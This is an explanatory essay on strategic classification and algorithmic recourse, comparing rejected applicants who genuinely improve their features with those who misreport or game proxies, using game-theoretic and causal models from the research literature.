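# Recourse versus manipulation: when rejected applicants improve their features and when they misreport them

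## The rejected applicant's two routes to acceptance

Lenders, universities, employers and insurers often use a statistical model to help decide on applications. The model takes recorded facts about a person and predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a student will finish the degree. A rejected applicant can often apply again and may do better by changing the facts, for example by paying off a debt or taking a second job. The applicant can also misreport the facts, by leaving out the debt or overstating the income. Misreporting is often easier but leaves the borrower just as risky, while changing the facts usually takes time and effort and can make the borrower safer to lend to. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

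### Features, scores and qualification

A *feature* is a recorded fact about an applicant that the decision rule uses, such as income, debt or the number of credit cards. The rule combines the features into a score and compares it with a threshold. For example, a lender might score every application from 0 to 100 and approve those scoring 60 or above. The lender wants to be repaid, and the score is only an estimate of how likely that is. The applicant's true chance of repaying is their *qualification*.

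The lender cannot directly observe whether an applicant is qualified. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) describe features as a layer between a person's underlying properties, which shape the features, and the evaluator, who judges the features. For example, a test score stands in for what a student has learned, but the student can raise it either by learning the material or by memorising tricks for that one test.

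In a loan application, the lender mostly learns the features from the applicant. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this with two numbers for each person, a true income and a declared income, which start out equal. Someone who gets a raise and declares it changes both numbers, while someone who invents a raise changes only the declared one. Repayment depends on the true income, but the bank's decision depends on the declared income. The bank could check, but checks cost money, and in the lending model of *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023) it can afford only a limited number of them.

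An applicant can raise a score in two ways without becoming more likely to repay. A *misreport* is a reported feature that differs from the true one. *Proxy gaming* is a real change in a feature that raises the score but leaves qualification unchanged. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to increase a credit score. The accounts exist, so a lender that checked would find the application accurate. *Manipulation* covers both misreporting and proxy gaming. *Improvement* is a real change in features that raises qualification, and telling it apart from proxy gaming requires some knowledge of what causes people to repay.

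### The order of play

Most models of this situation are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Podimata (2025), sets out the steps. For a lender, they are as follows.

1. Each applicant arrives with true features, which the lender cannot see.
2. The lender fixes its rule and announces it.
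3. The applicant, who knows the rule and their own features, decides which features to present.
4. The lender applies the rule to the features it receives.

The applicant's payoff is the value of the decision minus the cost of getting from the true features to the presented ones. The *best response* is the option with the highest payoff. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, a rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that reaches the threshold if its cost is below 1, and otherwise changes nothing. Applicants who already pass have no reason to change anything. Those who do make changes stop at the threshold, since going further adds cost without changing the decision. The theory therefore predicts a cluster of applications just above the threshold, whether the changes are real or false.

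One assumption in this game that deserves some suspicion is that the lender moves first and then sticks to its rule. Podimata traces this assumption to the older literature on Stackelberg games, where a public announcement gives the leader the power to commit. Banking regulation provides a separate reason to accept it. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* points out that regulators typically require a bank to show that its model is a valid predictor and to use it consistently on all applicants for a period of time.

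The assumption that applicants know the rule is harder to defend. Podimata calls it far from the truth and says that no model of partly informed applicants has become standard. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, so a decision-maker who does not know that estimate cannot fully predict what they will do. The game with a public rule is best read as a baseline, useful because the applicant's behavior follows entirely from costs and benefits that one can write down.

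### Strategic classification and the applicant who games the rule

The field that studies this game takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper begins with the finding that a student's success correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' household. An admissions model would therefore put weight on that number. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

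In their version of the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant may then alter the input at a cost. Contestant scores +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it alters the input whenever it can turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2. (The exact values don't affect the argument.) Jury scores a point when its decision matches the correct classification of Contestant's *original* features, so real improvement doesn't count. Suppose a family buys a hundred books and the child reads every one of them. If the child was below standard before, the model still treats admission as an error.

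The assumption that changing features leaves the true label unchanged makes more sense for the problems it came from. Earlier work on learning against an adversary dealt with spam and network intrusion, and Brückner and Scheffer had modeled it as a Stackelberg game. A spammer who rewords a message is still a spammer. Hardt and colleagues ran experiments on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where their classifier beat a standard one even with only a small amount of gaming. The assumption fits loans less well, because paying down a debt changes the borrower's actual financial position.

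The 2015 paper's definition of gaming covers methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules", which fits the unread books and makes them a case of proxy gaming. Later authors often describe strategic classification as the study of deception, with inflated income as the stock example. The mathematics fits both readings. As long as qualification stays fixed, a real book in the attic and an invented book on the form harm the school's predictions equally. Their effects differ only when someone checks, because an inspector would catch the invented book and pass the unread one.

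If no change is ever real, the decision-maker should use a stricter rule. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) calculate how much stricter it should be when the rule adds up weighted features. If an applicant can profitably gain up to ten points, the decision-maker raises the threshold by ten. They then drop the assumption that every change is fake and let applicants who reach better features also gain the better odds of being qualified that go with them. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold is then at least the ordinary one and at most the fully raised one. A lender that treats every change as fake will therefore tend to set its threshold too high when some changes are genuine.

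### Algorithmic recourse and the applicant who follows advice

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on, such as income but not age. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but can't undo having earned it.

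Ustun and colleagues' method searches through all the changes open to a particular person and finds the easiest one that turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the search finds none, the person provably has no recourse under this model. Otherwise, it produces a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset. In their hypothetical example, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. United States law already requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice with the principal reason. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding the flipset to this notice, which would turn an explanation into a *recourse recommendation*, advice on which changes would reverse the decision.

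They also showed that the honest route can become harder for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders, they trained several versions of a model, varying a setting that controls how many features the model uses. Test error hardly changed, but the median person with recourse had to shift some feature by at least 20 percentiles of the population at one end of the range and at least 39 at the other. Under the models that used fewer features, some people lost recourse altogether.

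This framework leaves out misreporting, because every action in it actually changes the person's features. Nobody in the model owes $3,250 and reports $1,000, even though the flipset has just supplied the lower figure. The search also checks only whether the decision flips, a limitation that Ustun and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion. If the recommended change does not improve the person's ability to repay, the advice may lead them into a loan on which they default. Ustun and colleagues suggest keeping only those actions that are also likely to improve repayment, and they mention features "prone to manipulation", such as social media presence. They also observe that American law requires explanations and credit bureaus offer tools that simulate a credit score, despite worries about gaming. These remarks are sensible, but the model does not incorporate them. Eight years later,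 Avasarala and colleagues find that most recourse methods still do not consider whether the recommended change improves true qualification.

### One game with both routes

Research on recourse and research on gaming describe the applicant's problem in almost identical terms, as finding the easiest change that turns a rejection into an acceptance. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, modelled the applicant with a set of available actions, an idea they took from Ustun and colleagues, and noted that the result is completely equivalent to the applicant in the earlier work on gaming. The two traditions disagree about what happens to the applicant's qualification after the change. The applicant's side of the formula doesn't specify this, so joining the traditions meant adding it.

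Kleinberg and Raghavan had already objected that earlier work treated all strategic effort as undesirable. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers, and the teacher sees only the marks. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, then included the decision-maker's advice in the strategic model. For example, a bank tells a customer that cutting her credit card debt by 20% will get her the loan, and she does so if the loan is worth the effort. Anticipating this, the bank picks the recommendation that makes repayment most likely among those she would be willing to follow, even when an easier one would also have secured the loan. The model still leaves out lying. They assume that people with given features repay at the same rate before and after everyone responds, so an applicant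 who moves to features with a higher repayment rate becomes more likely to repay. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, allow for both good and bad changes by sorting features into immutable, improvable and manipulable ones. Changing an improvable feature, such as education, affects the true outcome, while changing a manipulable one, such as social media presence, does not. They treat features with unknown effects as manipulable, and they expect manipulation to be easier than improvement. The sorting is simple, but it classifies an action by the feature it changes, which works poorly for the most important features in lending, such as reported income, which can rise because of a second job or a false entry on a form.

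*Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* removes this restriction. Any applicant in its model can change a feature, falsely report the same change, or do neither, and the lender sees only the report. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *To Give or Not to Give?*, where recourse changes a person's true features and therefore their chance of a good outcome, while a misreport changes neither. There is now about as much work that allows for both improvement and gaming as work on gaming alone, according to the literature review in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026).

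### The lender and its applicants

Approval by the lender with the threshold of 60 is worth 1 to every applicant, and refusal is worth 0. Applicants differ in their shortfall, the number of points by which their true score falls below 60. Someone at 58 is 2 points short, and someone at 35 is 25 points short. The literature also uses this single-score simplification. For instance, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives each applicant one observable score and a hidden state, qualified or unqualified.

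A rejected applicant has the three options that Couto and colleagues describe: leave the application as it is at no cost, misreport at a low cost, or improve and report truthfully at a high cost. The *recourse cost* is the lowest cost of a real change that makes up the shortfall, and the *misreporting cost* is the lowest cost of a false report that does so. Suppose two applicants both start with a score of 35. One spends a year paying off debts and reaches 60, and the other still owes the full amount but reports debts low enough to score 60. Both applications show the same score, so the lender approves both unless it checks them.

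## What separates improvement from manipulation

A third applicant who starts at 35 opens several credit accounts, never uses them and also reaches 60. The application is accurate, but this applicant is no more likely to repay than before. Concealing debts, opening unused accounts and paying off debts change different things:

| Action | True feature | Reported feature | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
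| Misreport | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Proxy gaming | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Improvement | changes | changes | rises |

An audit would expose only the concealed debts. To tell the unused accounts from the repaid debts, the lender would have to know whether the change improved the borrower's qualification. Waiting to see whether the borrower repays isn't enough, because the lender never sees whether the same person would have repaid without the change.

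### The causal test

Miller and colleagues distinguish improvement from gaming by what an action causes. An action is improvement if it changes the outcome for the better, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate this with a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be predicted not to have Covid but is just as infected as before, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk of infection.

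A causal graph makes the test precise. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. This can affect only the variables reached by following the arrows forward from it. The arrow runs from infection to cough, so suppressing the cough leaves the infection in place.

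A model can predict well even if no one knows which features cause the outcome. In Miller and colleagues' example, a software company notices that candidates with more open-source contributions are better engineers. Contributing may improve their skills, or skilled engineers may contribute more. The company's predictions are equally good in both cases, but a candidate who contributes more to get hired becomes a better engineer only in the first.

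Two variables can also be correlated because they share a cause. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that income might cause repayment while education only predicts it, since both education and repayment reflect socioeconomic background. In that case, another degree would not make an applicant more likely to repay, although it might well make them a better engineer. Whether education is a cause or a proxy therefore depends on the outcome, so calling a feature "improvable" means little without naming the outcome.

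Misreports fit into the same graph if true income and declared income are separate nodes. Inventing a raise is then an intervention on declared income, which has no arrow to repayment. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* can therefore define gaming as any action that affects the observable feature but not the true attribute, which covers both lies and unused accounts.

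Miller and colleagues also apply the test to whole decision rules. They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[outcome after applicants respond to f] − E[outcome before],

where E is the average over the population. If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement, and otherwise they say it incentivizes gaming. Because this is an average, a rule can pass even though many applicants game it, provided others improve enough.

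Checking whether a rule uses proxies doesn't reveal whether it encourages improvement or manipulation. Miller and colleagues show this with an abstract example that fits an exam. Suppose knowledge raises ability, ability raises the exam score, and the rule looks only at the score, which causes nothing. An applicant can raise knowledge by a and the score by b, and gains b from doing so. Let the cost be 0.625a² + 0.5b² − 0.5ab, where the last term means that studying makes the score easier to raise. The best response is then a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, so ability rises by 0.5 even though the rule uses only a proxy. Without the last term, the applicant sets a to zero and only inflates the score. Whether applicants take the actions that would raise ability therefore depends on the costs, which the causal graph doesn't show.

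### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity. They argue that such failures have a common source, which is that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. They prove this requirement by showing that if a procedure could find such a rule whenever one exists, its answers would reveal the causal graph.

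1. The designer knows how the features and the outcome vary together in the population, and what each change costs applicants. The task is to find a rule with I(f) above zero, or to report correctly that there is none.
2. An action can change the outcome only by changing one of its causes.
3. Wherever an arrow runs from one variable to another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average.
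4. Now take two directly linked variables without knowing which way the arrow runs. Treat one as the outcome, let applicants change the other for free, and make every other change too expensive to be worthwhile.
5. If the arrow points to the outcome, some free change raises it (by premise 3), and Miller and colleagues construct a rule that rewards exactly that change. The procedure must therefore return a rule. If the arrow points the other way, no free change can help (by premise 2), and the procedure must report failure. Its answer reveals the arrow's direction.
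6. Repeating this for every link gives the direction of every arrow. Data on how variables vary together can't supply all these directions in general, so the procedure must draw on causal knowledge from somewhere else.

Premise 3 can fail. Suppose the outcome equals a feature multiplied by random noise that averages zero. Raising the feature spreads the outcomes further apart but never raises their average, so no rule can reward improvement even though the feature causes the outcome. Miller and colleagues prove that the premise holds in a large class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Their setting also excludes hidden common causes, such as the socioeconomic background in the education example. Real lending data surely contain some, which seems to make the designer's job harder.

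The more important limit is that the imagined procedure has to work for any outcome and any costs, whereas a lender cares about one outcome. The lender doesn't need to know the whole causal graph. But to reward people for paying off debt, it does need to know that having less debt makes them likelier to repay, and that they will choose to pay it off rather than do something easier.

The proof does not make that question unanswerable either. Miller and colleagues write that their results are not hardness or impossibility results, and point to later work in which applicants' own responses help to uncover causes. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the decision-maker does not know at first which features matter and uses strategic behavior to find out. If applicants raise a feature and their outcomes don't improve, the feature was probably a proxy.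 *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes related methods that experiment indirectly over time or use a series of published rules as a natural experiment, but notes that they only work for predicting a number, not a yes-or-no outcome. This approach could also be expensive, since a lender might discover a proxy by lending to people who gamed it.

Much of the earlier research avoided the problem by assuming the answer. According to Miller and colleagues, some papers assumed that the evaluator knows which efforts help, and others treated every feature as a cause. Several papers also build the answer into their cost functions, by assuming that an action has a cost only if it raises qualification, and that the cost grows with the improvement. Anyone who had such a cost function could find the causes by checking which changes have a cost.

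### Three kinds of recourse recommendation

A lender that advises rejected applicants faces the same question when it decides what its advice should achieve. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) sets out three definitions. In these, x is the applicant's current features, c is the cost of a change, and do(a) means that the applicant takes action a. L̂ = 1 means that the model accepts the applicant, and L = 1 means that the applicant is actually qualified. The superscript p marks values after the action, and t is the probability of success that the advice must reach.

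- A *counterfactual explanation* is the cheapest set of features that the model accepts: minimize c(x, x′) subject to L̂(x′) = 1.
- *Causal recourse* is the cheapest action that probably leads to acceptance: minimize c(x, a) subject to P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- *Improvement-focused causal recourse* is the cheapest action that probably makes the applicant qualified: minimize c(x, a) subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

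The flipsets of Ustun and colleagues are a form of counterfactual explanation, which compares two lists of features and leaves out how changing one feature affects the others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. A rejected applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would be advised to earn 0.5 more, which works only if their spending stays the same. People who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by half of any extra income, the applicant has to earn an extra 1, and if it rises by the full amount, no raise is enough. Causal recourse accounts for this effect, but its goal is still to change the decision.

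The main example from König, Fokkema and colleagues is a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a busy profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. In the causal graph, the degree leads to qualification, which leads to GitHub activity. Free tools can also generate daily commits (recorded changes to code) automatically. Suppose a rejected applicant has neither a degree nor a busy profile, and either would be enough for acceptance.

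A counterfactual explanation recommends the accepted profile that takes less effort to reach, which of the two is the one with many commits. Causal recourse gives the same advice, because generating commits reliably changes the model's decision and the method's constraint doesn't involve skill. Improvement-focused recourse rules out generating commits, however easy it is, because it leaves the applicant's chance of being qualified unchanged, below t. It recommends getting the degree instead. König and colleagues add that many applicants who follow the advice about commits may find it worthless once the company refits its model.

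In the 2022 paper, König and colleagues simulated a similar case, with experience and education as causes of programming skill and GitHub statistics as its effects. Under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, the original model accepted everyone who followed the advice, but almost none were qualified. Under improvement-focused recourse, between 93% and 98% became qualified, and a similar share were accepted. Following that advice took far more effort, with averages from 4.7 to 11.2 on the paper's scale, compared with less than 0.3 for seven of the eight versions of causal recourse.

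These figures depend on the costs that König and colleagues chose. One step of education or experience cost 5 and one commit cost 0.0001, so any method that could recommend commits would do so. The simulation shows that the two acceptance-based definitions allow such advice, but not how often lenders or employers would give it. In another simulation in the same paper, every feature was a cause, so gaming was impossible. Perhaps more surprisingly, only 43% to 49% of those who followed causal recourse there ended up qualified. The advice took them just past the model's threshold, which was a 50% chance of being qualified.

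Applicants have little reason to follow advice meant to make them qualified unless it also gets them accepted. König and colleagues show that if an action makes someone qualified with probability γ, and the model accepts people whose predicted chance of being qualified is above t, then the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%. The guarantee requires a model that still predicts accurately after people have acted. The method as a whole requires at least a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available. Improvement-focused recourse therefore runs into the obstacle that Miller and colleagues described. It still has an advantage over advice aimed only at acceptance, because a company that promises to honor such advice has made what König and colleagues call "a binding commitment to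 misclassification".

### Five hard cases

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) gives the number of open bank accounts as an example of a feature that people can game to raise their FICO credit score. Opening an account and never using it is proxy gaming. But Ustun and colleagues' hypothetical flipset included opening a savings account, and a person who puts money into it each month may well become a safer borrower. Both people have changed the same feature by the same amount, so the causal test has to apply to everything the person does. The lender's record may show only part of that.

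Most test-coaching courses presumably teach both the subject and tricks for the test. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) allows for such mixtures by letting true qualification depend on the combination of improvement and gaming. A higher score after coaching doesn't show how much of each took place, and it may not even be due to the coaching. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability has probably changed little, but sleep and stress may have changed, and either could affect the score.

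*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) compares two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit, who each receive $1,200. One puts it all toward the card, and the other puts $600 toward the card and saves $600. Their finances are almost equally sound (the first saves some interest), but the first ends up with the higher credit score because scores depend on how much of the credit limit a person uses. A borrower who clears the card just before applying and runs the balance up again afterwards has really reduced a debt, and debt is plausibly a cause of default. But in the FICO data in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, default means falling 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. One month of lower debt can hardly affect that, so this is proxy gaming, though it would be improvement if the borrower kept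 the balance down.

**Correcting an error in one's file.** When an applicant has someone else's debt removed from their file, the record becomes more accurate. The correction is therefore not a misreport, and it isn't proxy gaming either, because no true feature has changed. The causal test alone would wrongly class it as gaming, since it changes the prediction without changing the chance of repayment, so the test works only once the record is accurate. König and colleagues (2022) distinguish recourse from *contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision as wrong, and note that a successful challenge may be another route to acceptance.

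Suppose an applicant has signed a contract for a job that starts next week and enters the new salary as current income. The entry is a misreport because it is false today. But repayment depends on income over the life of the loan, which the contract has raised, so signing it was also an improvement. If the form had asked for expected income, the same figure would have been honest and the loan just as risky. The job could still fall through, which gives the lender a reason to want the start date.

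### A proposal to do without labels

Judging actions one by one takes knowledge that lenders often lack. Shrivastava and colleagues criticize earlier work on these grounds for relying on causal graphs, lists of improvable features or fixed sets of possible improvements. In their alternative, which needs no advance labels, the lender uses past data to estimate η(x), the share of people with features x who turn out to be qualified. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that η stays the same after applicants respond, so in their model, applicants who move to features with a higher η become more likely to be qualified.

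Suppose 40% of people with the old features repay and 60% of people with the new ones do. Of the people who switch to the new features and would not have repaid before, one third, or (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), count as improved. The other two thirds have changed their features without becoming qualified. In this model, improvement and manipulation are different results of the same action, and how many people fall into each group depends on where the lender sets its rule.

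Two further assumptions make the problem tractable. The first is that the odds of being qualified depend on a weighted sum of the features and never fall as that sum rises. The second is that changing a feature has a fixed cost per unit. Applicants who respond then raise only the feature that adds most to the score for its cost. In an experiment on FICO data about home equity credit, 47 of the 92 applicants who changed their features under this method improved, compared with 17 of 44 under a classifier that treats every change as fake. The method's error rate was 22.0%, compared with 32.5% for that classifier. Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that if η is too hard to learn, the rule that treats every change as fake still makes no more errors than one that ignores applicants' responses.

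However, the experiments can't test the central assumption, because nobody observed these applicants after a real change. Shrivastava and colleagues simulated the new outcomes from an estimate of η, so the finding that 47 applicants improved depends on the assumption that people with better features have better odds. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez had relied on a similar assumption, and Miller and colleagues point out that treating qualification as a function of the features amounts to assuming that the features cause it.

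At the software company, applicants with many commits are more often good engineers, so η is higher for them. The method would therefore wrongly count an applicant as more likely to be qualified after generating commits automatically, or even inventing them. Shrivastava and colleagues partly anticipate this when they write that their assumption suits features that represent skills or substantive credentials "rather than mere signals". But someone then has to decide which features are mere signals, and the method was meant to avoid that labelling. They leave to future work causal models that separate genuine improvement from gaming.

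## When improving costs less than misreporting

Applicants usually know whether they are improving or misreporting, even when the lender can't tell. They can therefore compare the cost of improving with the cost of misreporting, and both with the value of being accepted.

### The best-response rule

Let c_R be the recourse cost and c_M the misreporting cost, and let acceptance be worth 1. Improving then pays 1 − c_R, misreporting 1 − c_M and doing nothing 0, so the best response is to:

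- improve if c_R is below both c_M and 1;
- misreport if c_M is below both c_R and 1;
- do nothing if neither cost is below 1.

Chen and colleagues apply this rule to rejected applicants who have received a recommendation. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* models the same three-way choice, but its misreporting cost includes only risk. That cost is the probability of an audit multiplied by what the applicant would then lose, which is the acceptance plus a constant fine. More generally, c_M also includes the effort of making the false report and any discomfort about lying.

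Suppose that improving costs the applicants in the running example 0.05 a point, while misreporting costs 0.30 plus 0.01 a point. For someone d points short of 60, c_R = 0.05d and c_M = 0.30 + 0.01d. The costs are equal when 0.04d = 0.30, which gives d = 7.5. Applicants less than 7.5 points short improve, and those further away misreport.

| True score | Shortfall | Recourse cost | Misreporting cost | Best response |
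|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | improve |
| 52.5 | 7.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | either |
| 45 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | misreport |
| 35 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.55 | misreport |
| 0 | 60 | 3.00 | 0.90 | misreport |

At these costs, every rejected applicant either improves or misreports, because even an applicant with a score of 0 can misreport for less than acceptance is worth. By this rule, the applicant with a score of 35 who spent a year paying off debts would have been better off misreporting, unless being out of debt was worth something in itself.

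If lying were impossible, misreporters between 7.5 and 20 points short would improve, and those with larger shortfalls would give up. The limit is 20 points because that is the value of acceptance divided by the cost per point of improvement. The same ratio sets the limit in the model of Shrivastava and colleagues. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) makes the same distinction: when the honest route costs more than acceptance is worth, deterring misreporting drives applicants away instead of leading them to improve.

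Improving costs less than misreporting at short distances only because every misreport, however small, has a fixed cost of 0.30. If that fixed cost were 0.15, the boundary would fall from 7.5 points to 3.75, and if it were zero, everyone would misreport. The model in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* has no fixed cost. Both actions have a constant cost per unit, and manipulation's is lower, so an applicant who considers only the current decision never improves.

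The risk of being caught is one plausible source of a fixed cost. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the cost of faking a feature is the cost of producing a large enough fake plus the chance of detection times the loss if caught. A 15% chance of losing 2, for example, adds 0.30 to the cost of a lie of any size. In their example, an applicant fakes an asset figure when the chance of detection is 5% and earns a credential when it is 40%, with every other cost the same.

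### When success is uncertain

Applicants rarely know in advance how many points an action will add. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* models this by giving each action a random effect on the score and a cost that does not depend on how far the applicant is below the threshold. Improving costs at least as much as misreporting, but is at least as likely to add any given number of points or more. The applicant's payoff is the chance of reaching the threshold minus the cost. Anyone who improves becomes qualified, but their score may still fall short, so some applicants bear the cost of improving and are still rejected.

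Suppose misreporting costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely, while improving costs 0.4 and adds between 0 and 20. For an applicant d points short:

- misreporting succeeds with probability 1 − d/10, so its payoff is 0.9 − d/10, which reaches zero at 9 points;
- improving succeeds with probability 1 − d/20, so its payoff is 0.6 − d/20, which reaches zero at 12 points.

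The two payoffs are both 0.3 at a shortfall of 6 points. Applicants less than 6 points short misreport, those between 6 and 12 points short improve, and those further away do nothing. Someone 2 points short has an 80% chance of acceptance by misreporting and a 90% chance by improving, and the extra 10 percentage points don't justify the extra cost of 0.3. At 8 points short, the chances are 20% and 60%, and the extra 40 percentage points do justify it.

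If improving costs c instead of 0.4, it is better than misreporting beyond 20(c − 0.1) points and is worth its cost up to 20(1 − c) points. As c rises, the first boundary rises and the second falls. They meet at c = 0.55, and above that nobody improves.

| Cost of improving | Who misreports | Who improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | within 2 points | 2 to 16 points short |
| 0.4 | within 6 points | 6 to 12 points short |
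| 0.5 | within 8 points | 8 to 10 points short |
| 0.6 | within 9 points | nobody |

The general result in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* allows any distribution of added points. Under a technical condition on how the payoffs cross, applicants respond in one of three ways, depending on how much improving costs relative to misreporting and how much more it achieves.

| Cost of improving | Responses, from the farthest applicants to the nearest |
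|---|---|
| Low | nothing, improve, misreport |
| Moderate | nothing, misreport, improve, misreport |
| High | nothing, misreport |

The moderate pattern never occurs in the example above because misreporting there adds at most 10 points, which is too few to get distant applicants accepted. Suppose instead that misreporting still costs 0.1 but can add anything from 0 to 20 points, while improving costs 0.4 and adds between 10 and 20. Applicants within 6 points misreport, those between 6 and 14 points short improve, and those between 14 and 18 points short misreport again. At 16 points short, for instance, improving has a 40% chance of success, which just covers its cost, while misreporting has a 20% chance and costs only 0.1, so misreporting is the better choice.

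The lender's threshold determines where these bands lie but not which pattern occurs. The paper's simulations with FICO credit scores can't show which pattern is common in real lending, because the costs are assumptions. For example, one set of costs puts misreporting at 0.1 and improving at 0.9 to produce the pattern in which nobody improves.

In all three patterns, the applicants nearest the threshold misreport. The paper suggests a parallel with education, where students who cheat are said to have higher grades on average. This is weak support because the source is a web page of cheating statistics, and cheating may itself have raised those students' grades.

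### Why the nearest applicants improve in one example and cheat in the other

The nearest applicants improve in the running example but misreport in the example with uncertain success. Uncertainty does not cause this difference. If both actions were certain to work but still cost 0.1 and 0.4, every applicant, including the nearest, would choose the one that costs 0.1.

The difference comes from the cost of closing a very small gap. Close to the threshold, either action is almost sure to succeed, so the applicant picks the one with the lower minimum cost. In the running example, an applicant half a point short can improve at a cost of 0.025, while the smallest lie costs just over 0.30. In the uncertain example, the smallest improvement available to the same applicant costs 0.4 and might add 20 points, while a lie costs only 0.1.

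Some real improvements can be made gradually, while others are all-or-nothing. A borrower can pay off a card balance in small amounts, but half a degree is usually worth much less than half of a whole one. The minimum effort needed to lie also varies, and it is less when a lender accepts whatever figure the applicant types than when it asks for documents. One would therefore expect the applicants nearest the cutoff to be mostly honest where they can pay down small debts and the lender asks for bank statements, and mostly dishonest where the only real improvement is a long course and nobody checks the certificate.

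This matters to the lender because a lower score usually means a lower chance of repayment. In the running example, the applicants with the lowest scores misreport, and accepting them is likely to be expensive. In the uncertain example with improvement at 0.4, the misreporters are all within 6 points of passing, so each one costs the lender less. A lender therefore can't work out its losses from the number of misreporters alone.

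### Improving and misreporting at once

So far, each applicant has taken only one route. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* allows applicants to combine the two, but proves in a lemma that doing so is never a best response. To see why, suppose an applicant makes a real change and also misreports.

1. If the real change reaches the threshold by itself, the misreport adds nothing except the risk of an audit. The applicant does better without it.
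2. If the real change falls short, the applicant needs the misreport anyway. Every report that passes the threshold wins the same acceptance, and the penalty for a lie of 2 points is the same as for one of 20. The real change therefore saves nothing, and the applicant does better without it.

The second step assumes that a large lie costs no more than a small one, which is stricter than necessary. In the running example, larger lies cost slightly more, but replacing one point of lying with one point of improvement only cuts the cost of lying by 0.01 and adds 0.05 for improving. As long as each action has a constant cost per point, an applicant has no reason to mix them unless the two costs are equal.

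The conclusion can fail when each additional unit of change costs more than the last. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, an applicant needs to raise one feature by 0.6 and can improve it, fake it or do both. An improvement of size δ costs 0.3δ², and a fake of size γ costs 0.1γ². Faking the whole 0.6 would cost 0.036, and improving by the whole 0.6 would cost 0.108. The cheapest option is to improve by 0.15 and fake the other 0.45, which costs 0.027.

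The mixture costs less because the first small part of each action costs almost nothing. The applicant does some of both, up to the point where a little more of either would cost the same. The fake part is then three times the real part because faking costs a third as much as a real change of the same size. If costs rose more steeply with distance, the split would move towards half and half, and if they were almost proportional to distance, it would move towards pure faking. This calculation still assumes that the penalty for getting caught is the same for a fake of any size, so the penalty doesn't change the proportions, but if the expected penalty is high enough, the applicant won't fake at all.

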